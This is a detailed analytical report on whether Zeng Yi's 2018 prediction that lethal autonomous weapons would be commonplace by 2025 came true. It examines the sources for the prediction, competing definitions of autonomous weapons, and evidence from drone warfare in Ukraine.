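# Zeng Yi's 2018 forecast that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025

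## What did Zeng Yi predict, and how do we know?

In October 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive of the Chinese state-owned arms maker NORINCO (China North Industries Group Corporation), predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute exactly which weapons count. Zeng was speaking at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference that the Chinese government hosts. In the same speech he said that no people would fight on future battlegrounds.

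The forecast is on record because one listener, Gregory Allen, described the speech in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in February 2019. Allen, an American researcher at CNAS, had attended the forum. Now that 2025 has passed, we can compare the forecast with events, but the record of what Zeng said is limited, and some of it is in Allen's words rather than Zeng's.

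### The forum and the speaker

China's defence ministry organises the Xiangshan Forum and invites foreign officials, officers and scholars. Allen's invitation came from the Academy of Military Science, a research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces), and from the China Institute of International Strategic Studies. The eighth forum ran from 24 to 26 October 2018. Yang Tiehu (2018) reported in *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*, an article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, that more than 500 delegates attended from 67 countries and seven international organisations. Artificial intelligence was on the agenda for the first time, and Zeng spoke in the session on AI and the changing form of war, held on the afternoon of 25 October.

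Claudio Bertolotti, head of research at Italy's Military Centre for Strategic Studies, was there with the Italian delegation. His *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare* gives Zeng's post as Vice-Director General of NORINCO Group. This fits Norinco's *中国兵器工业集团公司2017年面向合格投资者公开发行公司债券（第一期）募集说明书* (2017), a prospectus for bond investors. It lists a Zeng Yi, born in 1965, who had been a deputy general manager since March 2011 and had earlier headed the China Ordnance Science Institute, a weapons research institute. The Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* is about a different person, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics.

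NORINCO's military business is mostly land weapons and ammunition. The Norinco prospectus lists tanks, artillery, rockets, missiles, bombs, fuzes, explosives, fire-control equipment and infantry weapons. The group also sells heavy trucks, railway wagons and petrochemicals. Allen ranks it as the third-largest defence company in China and the ninth-largest in the world by revenue.

### What Allen attributes to Zeng

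Allen's account of the speech consists of a few short quotations with paraphrase in between. It contains several claims, only one of which has a date.

The most sweeping prediction is a direct quotation from Zeng: "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." He does not say when in the quotation.

The date comes in the next sentence, where Allen paraphrases Zeng as predicting that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. The date applies only to the weapons, and it is a deadline. "As early as 2025" would have been a much weaker claim because it allows any later year. Allen introduces the passage as a description of what the company and China expected from AI weapons, so it is unclear whether Zeng meant that they would be commonplace in China's forces or everywhere.

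Allen then again quotes Zeng directly on the company's confidence. Zeng said that more and more military use of AI is "inevitable" and that "We are sure about the direction and that this is the future." In these quotations, he does not express the same certainty about the pace.

Zeng also compared today's mechanized equipment to the human hand and the AI systems of future wars to the brain. He thought AI "may completely change" the command structure from one dominated by humans to one dominated by an "AI cluster". Allen calls these opinions remarkable and adds that Zeng did not elaborate on them. Elsewhere Allen quotes him as saying that AI will "bring about a leapfrog development" in military technology. The remarks on command and leapfrogging are undated, like the one about empty battlegrounds. Combining all these remarks with the 2025 forecast would produce a prediction of wars between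 robots under machine command by 2025, which Allen does not attribute to Zeng.

### Two witnesses

Allen and Bertolotti agree on much of what Zeng said. In Bertolotti's one-paragraph summary, Zeng said that AI is rapidly transforming the traditional "mechanic system" of combat, that it will increasingly influence command and control, and that automatic systems will take a leading role, particularly in training and direct combat. Allen's account has the same starting point in mechanized equipment and the same upheaval in command. There is little reason to doubt that Zeng gave the speech or that this was its gist.

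But Bertolotti mentions neither 2025 nor a battlefield without people. He was summarising a whole session in one short paragraph, so he would have left out most of what each speaker said. Still, a note-taker at a defence conference would be expected to record a seven-year deadline for autonomous weapons, and "a leading role" in combat is a good deal milder than "no people fighting". The two accounts are compatible with Zeng having said everything Allen attributes to him, but also with a more hedged speech from which Allen picked the boldest lines. The omission should lower confidence in the date, but probably only a little.

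There are several reasons to trust Allen's account. He took part in the forum himself; *The military applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Bertolotti's companion piece on the same event, lists him among the speakers. He names Zeng and the day of the speech, and he published within four months, when many people who had attended could have contradicted him. But he cites no recording or transcript of Zeng's words, and no transcript or Chinese press report of the speech has come to light. Yang Tiehu's article covers the session but quotes a different participant and does not mention Zeng. The only source for the year 2025 is therefore Allen's paraphrase.

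The witnesses also seem to have understood one of Zeng's main phrases differently. Allen quotes him as saying that "Intelligence supremacy will be the core of future warfare", and places the remark among others about AI taking over command, so he evidently took it to mean superior machine intelligence. In Bertolotti's version, the winners are those with supremacy "in the intelligence sector", where support from AI is becoming paramount. That sounds like having better information about the enemy, a use of AI that Bertolotti's companion piece discusses at length. English uses the same word for both ideas, but Chinese uses *zhineng* (智能) for the capacity to think and *qingbao* (情报) for information about an adversary. If Zeng spoke Chinese, he had to choose one, and his talk of hands and brains makes Allen's reading more likely. Still, if two attentive professionals could understand "intelligence"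 differently after hearing the same speech, something similar could have happened with "autonomous".

### Unmanned, autonomous and intelligentized weapons

An unmanned weapon has no person aboard, but a remote operator may still steer and fire it. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, distinguishes unmanned, autonomous and "intelligentized" weapons in her study of Chinese usage, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), and warns that definitions vary.

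Zeng's remark about people and his forecast about weapons can come true or fail separately. A battlefield could have no soldiers and no autonomous weapons on it if human operators controlled every machine from bunkers elsewhere. Autonomous weapons could also be commonplace while infantry still held the trenches.

If Zeng's original phrase was closer to "unmanned weapons" or "intelligent weapons", he made a much easier prediction than the one Allen reports. There is no evidence that he did, but we can't rule it out without his original words. Allen himself moves between these categories. Right after the forecast, he calls Zeng's comments consistent with China's programmes for autonomous military vehicles and with its exports of unmanned systems. A few lines later, he concedes that remote operators control many current drones. He says that Chinese officials generally expected autonomy to grow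 from there, and cites one small armed helicopter drone, the Blowfish A2, as a sign that it already had.

Much of Zeng's speech draws on the PLA's concept of "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) war. Chinese military writers describe modern war as developing in stages. Mechanized war relies on engines and armour, and informationized war on sensors and networks. Intelligentized war, the stage they expect next, centres on AI. Zeng's image of the mechanical hand and the AI brain is roughly a summary of this scheme. He was not alone in using it. The day before, at the same forum, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had spoken of a military revolution centred on information technology and "intelligent technology". According to Allen, Ding wanted to use that revolution to narrow the gap with the world's most advanced forces.

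Zeng's forecast was orthodox in its direction but set a bold date. According to the Norinco prospectus, the official modernization plan aimed to basically complete mechanization and make major progress on informationization by 2020. On that timetable, the PLA would still be finishing the first stage two years after Zeng spoke, yet he expected a signature technology of the third stage to be in everyday use only five years after that. China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield?*, from early 2019, also describes PLA concepts for "intelligent operations" as only beginning to take shape.

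The leapfrog theory holds that a latecomer can skip a stage that others had to go through, as countries with few landlines went straight to mobile phones. A Chinese think-tank scholar told Allen that the United States was likely to overspend on its mature systems and neglect the new ones that would make them obsolete. If that were right, unfinished mechanization would not hold China back very much. This is a coherent argument for moving fast, but it does not explain why Zeng chose 2025, and neither witness reports him giving a reason. The year was already familiar from Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy that Beijing released in 2015, so his choice may reflect government planning more than an engineering estimate.

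Official doctrine moved more slowly than his forecast would suggest. In December 2024, Chai and Hsieh (2024) of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research still wrote that the PLA might shift from preparing to win informationized wars to preparing to win intelligentized ones. In the same paper, *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, they judged that China could not overcome the American lead in military AI in the short term.

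### The rest of the room

Other speakers in the session also expected AI to change war, but several of them thought soldiers would still have a role. Major General Praveen Chandra Kharbanda, of an Indian army think tank, thought that robots, controlled remotely or by AI, would support troops without entirely replacing them. He thought they could even protect the primacy of humans in war, especially against irregular forces. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a professor at Quaid-i-Azam University in Pakistan, asked whether AI was capable of combat at all. He expected it to matter first at the tactical level, and argued that it would stop being a crucial factor in a direct ground war between equally capable armies.

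Enthusiasm extended beyond the Chinese side. ANM Muniruzzaman, who heads a security institute in Bangladesh, spoke of a true revolution that would be deadly for those who failed to adapt. Leonid Konik, chief executive of a Russian company, described AI as a launching platform for future autonomous weapons and expected those who overlooked ethics to take the lead on the battlefield. Bertolotti gives no dates for these expectations but also omits Zeng's, so Zeng may not have been the only one to offer a date.

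Yang Yi, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, was one of the Chinese participants. She told Yang Tiehu that AI would create entirely new modes of combat, and that it was in a phase of "wild growth" with no international rules. A later paper from her association, published by the Stanley Center (2020), comes close to Zeng's forecast but gives no year. It predicts that "autonomous confrontation between weapon systems" will become commonplace as sensors and algorithms improve, and suggests that there may be no alternative in very fast wars with hypersonic weapons and swarms. Apart from its deadline, Zeng's forecast was therefore a respectable opinion among Chinese specialists, including those who work on arms control.

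Zeng also had a commercial interest in the forecast. NORINCO supplies every branch of the Chinese military as well as the armed police, according to the South China Morning Post's *Corruption in China*, and China Services Info's *China North Industries Group Corporation Limited (Norinco Group)* (2019) describes the company as the army's main source of equipment. At Xiangshan he was addressing his largest customer, together with defence officials from dozens of countries that might buy weapons abroad. Telling them that AI weapons were inevitable and nearly here was good marketing, which is a reason to discount the date, but not entirely. An executive at that level knows what his engineers are working on and what the army has asked for, which few outside forecasters do. The Norinco prospectus already listed "intelligentized munitions" among the group's core military capabilities, although for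 ammunition that label may mean little more than precision guidance.

Allen used the speech as evidence of attitudes, not as a forecast for readers to rely on. He quoted it to support his judgement that most of China's leadership saw growing military use of AI as inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively, even while Chinese diplomats expressed worry about an arms race. One official had told him privately that AI could lower the threshold for military action, because states that risk no casualties may be more willing to attack. Allen contrasted such worries with the attitude of Zeng, who looked forward to battlegrounds without people.

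Zeng's remarks are useful but limited evidence about China's leadership. He was more than an ordinary businessman, because the central government directly manages NORINCO, but a deputy general manager does not set national policy. Allen himself warns that any generalisation about China's leaders is bound to oversimplify. Judging the forecast now depends on the exact year, but whether Zeng said 2025 or 2030 hardly mattered to Allen's argument. That may be why Allen gives the year without quotation marks.

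## What would count as the forecast coming true?

Allen does not report Zeng defining either "lethal autonomous weapons" or "commonplace", and whether the forecast came true depends heavily on both definitions. One widely used definition of autonomous weapons covers equipment that navies had carried for decades, so by that definition the forecast would have been close to true when Zeng made it. The definition the Chinese government proposed in 2018 covers almost nothing that anyone would want to build.

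### The broad definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The definition appears in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, an ICRC statement for a later Xiangshan Forum.

The US Defense Department's definition is nearly the same. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", which made little difference because, as Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

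Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so a weapon running on a very simple computer can qualify. Under the directive, a gun that will fire without human action is autonomous even if a sailor is watching the screen and could stop it. Weapons that attack only what a person has selected are classed separately as "semi-autonomous", even if they guide themselves to the target. Most homing missiles are semi-autonomous.

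### China's five conditions

In April 2018, six months before Zeng's speech, China submitted its own definition to a group of government experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. China's definition had five conditions, which it repeated with small changes in a 2022 paper. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the later version:

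- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- Full autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

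China had used the five conditions to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022 it kept the conditions but applied them only to "unacceptable" ones, which it wanted to prohibit. It proposed to regulate a second class, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they remain under human control and people can intervene at any time.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) interprets the conditions as cumulative, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban. That seems right, and it means the ban would cover very few weapons. A weapon that kills regardless of target, cannot be stopped and changes in ways its makers did not foresee would endanger the army that launched it, so China could offer to ban such weapons without giving up anything it was likely to want.

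The ICRC noted parallels between China's two classes and its own proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. But the ICRC would prohibit far more. Its ban would cover every autonomous weapon that targets people and every unpredictable one, including those controlled by machine learning.

Zeng probably did not have the five conditions in mind. China's delegation called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons in the same month that China submitted the conditions. An executive of a state arms company is unlikely to have announced at Xiangshan that weapons his government wanted to ban would be commonplace within seven years.

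### Why states have not settled on a definition

The CCW talks have gone on for more than a decade. A definition would determine which weapons any new rules applied to, so states that make or plan to buy such weapons have a reason to keep theirs outside it. Because the expert group works by consensus, a single state can also block wording it dislikes.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in 2025. Most other states wanted to drop it, arguing that killing is an effect of how people use a weapon and that the word could leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or destroy objects.

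States also disagreed about whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to require a weapon to identify, select and engage its target, partly to keep guided missiles out. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those who thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might narrow the scope too much. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, includes "identify", with a note that allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later.

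On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a working description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers any set of weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, and kill someone in the process, without the operator doing anything. This is much closer to the American definition than to China's five conditions, because it doesn't require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

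The hardest part was deciding how much human choice takes a weapon out of the category. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair put an interpretation on record shortly before the adoption. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense if the people planning an attack have picked out the particular enemy formation it is sent against, but it is autonomous if they have only named a class of targets and the weapon picks from it. The chair added that the classification depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

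Several states disliked the exemption for human-chosen groups. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ireland backed an objection from Brazil and Pakistan in the debate of 31 August. Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates after launch. Bangladesh wanted the wording to specify that a human had determined each individual target in the group. The ICRC, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the draft description workable and urged states not to narrow it.

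In a modern network, a sensor may spot a target, software elsewhere may confirm it and another machine may fire. The components that make up the "weapon" can therefore change from one attack to the next, as EJIL: Talk! points out. This also complicates any attempt to count these weapons.

The description is not legally binding, and the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, in November 2026, did not change that. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the United States was among the countries that opposed such a mandate. Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"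 and left its legal status open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward.

China's position is less blunt than the American or Russian one. It says it supports a binding agreement, but only "when conditions are ripe", which the Lieber Institute takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, China abstained on a resolution urging progress towards such an agreement, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Since China also favours a very narrow definition of what to ban, it loses little by waiting for agreement on definitions.

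### Four weapons, three definitions

Four generic weapons show how much the choice of definition matters.

| Weapon | Broad definition (ICRC, US) | China's five conditions | CCW description of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic anti-missile gun | Counts | Does not count (meets one) | Probably counts |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Counts | Does not count (meets three) | Counts |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Does not count | Does not count (meets one or two) | Does not count, unless it can also choose targets |
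| Drone sent to attack whatever it finds in an area | Counts | Does not count (meets four at most) | Counts |

The ship's gun has a radar that tracks approaching objects and a computer that calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. In automatic mode it fires without an order, because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. The gun therefore meets the broad definition. Of China's conditions, it meets only lethality, since the crew can switch it off, it fires only at objects that behave like threats, and it doesn't learn. The CCW description is harder to apply because a missile has nobody aboard. But the gun could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, and the chair's interpretation depends on what a weapon can do.

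A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles an area until a target is found, then dives on it. The radar-hunting kind searches for signals from enemy air-defence radars. Its operators choose the area and the type of signal but do not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. If it has no radio link, nobody can recall it. It is then lethal, fully autonomous and impossible to terminate, but it is not indiscriminate or able to evolve. Such a weapon fits neither of China's later classes, because it fails two of the conditions for "unacceptable" and the "acceptable" class requires that people be able to intervene at any time.

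With terminal guidance, software steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the drone keeps following it even if jamming cuts the connection. Such a drone does not count under any of the three definitions because a human chose the target, though some people loosely call it autonomous. The exception is a drone whose software can also pick targets by itself, which might count under the CCW description even on flights when the pilot chooses the target.

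The last drone flies to a patch of ground, searches it with a camera and attacks whatever its software recognises as a target. Most people imagine this when they hear the term "lethal autonomous weapon". If it has no radio link and its makers set it to attack anything that moves, it meets four of China's five conditions. It still fails the fifth if its software doesn't change during the mission.

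The broad definition makes the forecast trivially true, because weapons that meet it were in use decades before 2018. The US Navy has had the Phalanx, an automatic gun, since 1980, and many other navies later bought it. Israel developed the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, around the end of the 1980s and sold some to China in the 1990s. Under China's definition, the forecast could hardly come true, because even a drone that attacks whatever it finds does not qualify.

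The best candidate for a fair test is the broad definition, excluding the types of weapon that already met it in 2018. Zeng was describing a change that AI would bring, so old naval guns should not count in his favour. The older weapons identify a target by one distinctive signature, usually with few other objects around that could match it. A drone that searches an area has to tell a military truck from a civilian one in a camera image, which is much harder and depends on modern AI. The forecast should be judged mainly on whether weapons of that sort became commonplace by 2025.

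### "Commonplace" and "by 2025"

"Commonplace" could mean that many armies own these weapons, that soldiers use them routinely in war, or that they make up a large share of the weapons used.

Ownership is the easiest to show, through contracts, deliveries and units that have received the weapons. Displays at arms fairs and films of tests are not enough, because many weapons never get past that stage. A manufacturer's claim that its product is autonomous also needs checking, since the word helps sell it. Even a genuine purchase is little evidence of use if the drones sit in a depot or the troops never switch on the autonomous mode.

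To show routine use, we would need evidence of repeated attacks by ordinary units, over months, in which software chose the targets. This is hard to establish from outside. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a person or a program chose the truck, and investigators can find a capable processor in the wreckage without learning what it was doing. Flight logs, military documents and detailed accounts from operators are better evidence, though manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy and armies often have reason to conceal it.

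Showing that autonomous weapons account for a large share of attacks requires a count of the attacks in which software chose the target and a count of all attacks by comparable weapons. The share depends on whether comparable weapons include only other drones or also shells and bombs. Both sides in Ukraine use so many piloted drones that thousands of autonomous attacks could still be a tiny fraction of the total.

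Routine use is closest to the ordinary meaning of "commonplace". The weapons would not have to do a large share of the firing, since helicopters are commonplace in war and fire only a small part of the ammunition. Owning the weapons would not be enough. But if Zeng meant only China's forces, we can test little beyond ownership, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. The nearest thing to routine use would be regular training with the weapons.

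Strictly, "by 2025" means before the year began, but in everyday speech it often includes the year, as Chinese planning targets usually do. We can't tell which Zeng meant without his original words, so the end of 2025 is the fairer deadline. The choice affects the result only if autonomous weapons became commonplace during 2025.

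## Were lethal autonomous weapons commonplace in war by the end of 2025?

Lethal autonomous weapons were probably not commonplace in war by the end of 2025. Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where people still chose the target in the great majority of drone attacks through the end of that year. The technology that spread was terminal guidance, which takes over only after a person has picked the target. The best evidence that autonomous weapons were commonplace concerns the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian analysts believe picked its own targets. One of these analysts estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day.

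### How a terminal-guidance attack works

First-person-view (FPV) drones carry out most of the small drone strikes in Ukraine. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers the drone into the target by hand, which takes skill and a working radio link. Both armies jam those links. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies writes in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose the drone on its final approach, when steering matters most.

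Terminal guidance hands control of that final approach to a computer on the drone, housed in a module about the size of a bar of soap. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies the drone to the area manually and searches the video feed for a target. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. After confirming a target, the pilot activates the lock, and the drone dives without needing further input, though he can still make small corrections if the link survives.

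The lock is most useful if the pilot can make it from outside the jammer's reach, so manufacturers have worked on extending its range. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics extended the range of its module from 400 metres to 2,000 by the summer of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). The newspaper describes an attack near the border village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator checked a building against a digital map, locked a third drone onto it and released it. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. The two men had chosen the building, so this was not an autonomous attack.

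### How far terminal guidance had spread

Bondar's study is the best source for 2024. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and concluded that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield. (Gregory Allen, who had reported Zeng's forecast, was her director by May 2025, when he introduced her talk at CSIS's public event *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*.) She could identify AI guidance in about 10,000, or 0.5%, of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024. She cautioned in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the real total might be much higher. That is plausible because manufacturers also sell AI guidance modules separately.

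Her interviewees put the hit rate at 10 to 20% for ordinary drones and 70 to 80% for drones with terminal guidance. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates, not trial results, and some came from people who sell the technology. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50% of the time by hand.

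Others were less impressed. Technicians working with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes one Ukrainian manufacturer who still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. He said it had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

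Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. We found no official figure for the share it reached, but we can work out a rough minimum. Ukraine's armed forces obtained 3 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the defence minister (Hubina, 2025). NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of the year. Auterion, a US-German software company, was due to send another 33,000 guidance kits by then, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of Financial Times reporting. Together these would equip just under 3% of the FPV drones. Other companies were also producing modules, so the true share was probably higher, although some modules may have sat in storage.

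The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* described AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly for terminal guidance, but the New York Times found drones under full human control "far more abundant" at the end of 2025. Both could be right if many units had a few AI-guided drones each. The share of drones with AI guidance was probably well short of half.

Russia took the same approach, with poor early results. Its Lancet loitering munition received a lock-on mode in 2023, but footage from January 2024 shows one locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale.

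That judgement was soon out of date, at least for terminal guidance. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, has basic machine vision as standard. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. The operator picks the target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without classifying it.

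### Why most drones stopped there

A drone that can finish its dive without a pilot already defeats a jammer near the target, which removes much of the reason to make it more autonomous. Both armies also use a simpler way to avoid jamming, which is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. The cable adds weight and limits range, but the pilot keeps control until impact.

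Choosing a target is also much harder for software than following one. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that AI on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a human, but could not reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason was that most of Ukraine's training footage came from cheap analogue cameras. Because both sides' infantry share the same woods and ruins, this is a strong reason to keep a person choosing the targets.

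Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, said that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that "massive deployment" was a different challenge. His company was working towards full autonomy, so he had little reason to play down the technology. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expected people to be fully or partly removed from targeting decisions by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described the AI in use as "mainly human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person approves each attack.

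Ukraine still had good reason to keep experimenting with drones that needed no pilot. Russia has roughly three times as much manpower as Ukraine, and each FPV drone needs a trained pilot, who is a prime target.

### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

The earliest well-known report comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted retreating convoys in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons, among them the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or how it knew that the drones had chosen targets autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to select the target. The report is decent evidence that the drone was in Libya but weak evidence that it attacked autonomously.

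Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, has made a much more explicit claim about a 2024 test. He told New Scientist, in a June 2026 article, that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in a "Terminator mode" to destroy whatever they found. He was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

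The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the strikes. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that human-operated drones later surveyed the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Another weapon could have hit them, because that stretch of front was heavily contested. If the account is true, these were lethal autonomous weapons by any reasonable standard. But it rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

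The V2U matters more for the forecast, because Russia used it repeatedly before the deadline. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. The drone carries a warhead of about three kilograms and a small Nvidia computer. It appears to navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukrainian military intelligence says the drone can also search for and select targets by itself.

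The figure of 30 to 50 launches a day comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us. If that rate held, Russia was launching about 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month, compared with about 400 Lancets in September.

But we don't know how many of those launches ended in an autonomous attack. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-data modems, which a pilot could use to fly the drone by hand. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have steered them to their targets. But a drone with no link might simply fly to stored coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The main evidence that the V2U does more than this is that it reportedly runs a neural network on board to recognise objects.

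The V2U's behaviour is harder to interpret. Beskrestnov described seven of the drones forming a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, then diving at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. He thought the drones' software had detected the crowd and selected it as a target. But this happened before V2Us stopped carrying modems, so pilots could have been responsible. If the software did select the targets, it either misclassified civilians as soldiers or counted civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

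Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, which seems right for the versions without a modem. The V2U comes closer to routine use than any other new autonomous weapon, since Russia launched it over several months and in several sectors. But the Institute for the Study of War described the spring launches as "test configurations" of two to six drones, and no known source gives a launch count for the later version. For comparison, 3 million FPV drones a year is more than 8,000 a day for Ukraine alone.

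Ukraine also had candidates. In May 2025 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mothership" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and autonomously find and strike targets such as parked aircraft, though it was still undergoing battlefield tests. A company called X-Drone had trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. But a drone can choose its own target without automating every step, so the V2U could still count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

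On 6 July 2026, after the forecast's deadline, a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drones used in such attacks had no antennas and carried Nvidia computers. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed that the drone had learned to recognise targets such as propane tanks.

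Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers from reporters' photographs of two other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site, points out that the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The physical evidence is still much better than for the 2024 test. But the autonomy was fairly narrow, because human operators had selected the gas station and the software apparently chose only what to hit there.

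Officials and experts treated the attack as part of an experiment that had begun in Zaporizhzhia that May. Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. If such attacks had been routine by the end of 2025, this one would probably not have made the news in August 2026.

### Outside Ukraine

The US Replicator programme, announced by the Pentagon in August 2023, had a deadline close to Zeng's. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but had reportedly delivered hundreds by around that time. Many of these would not have counted as lethal autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon used "autonomous" loosely. The first purchase it named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator chooses the target.

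Radar-hunting munitions such as Israel's Harpy, which predate the forecast by decades, remained in service with several armies. India used the Harop, a descendant of the Harpy, against Pakistani air defences in May 2025, but an operator normally watches through the Harop's camera and can direct the attack. Neither Replicator nor these older weapons much changes the conclusion drawn from Ukraine.

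### People were still fighting

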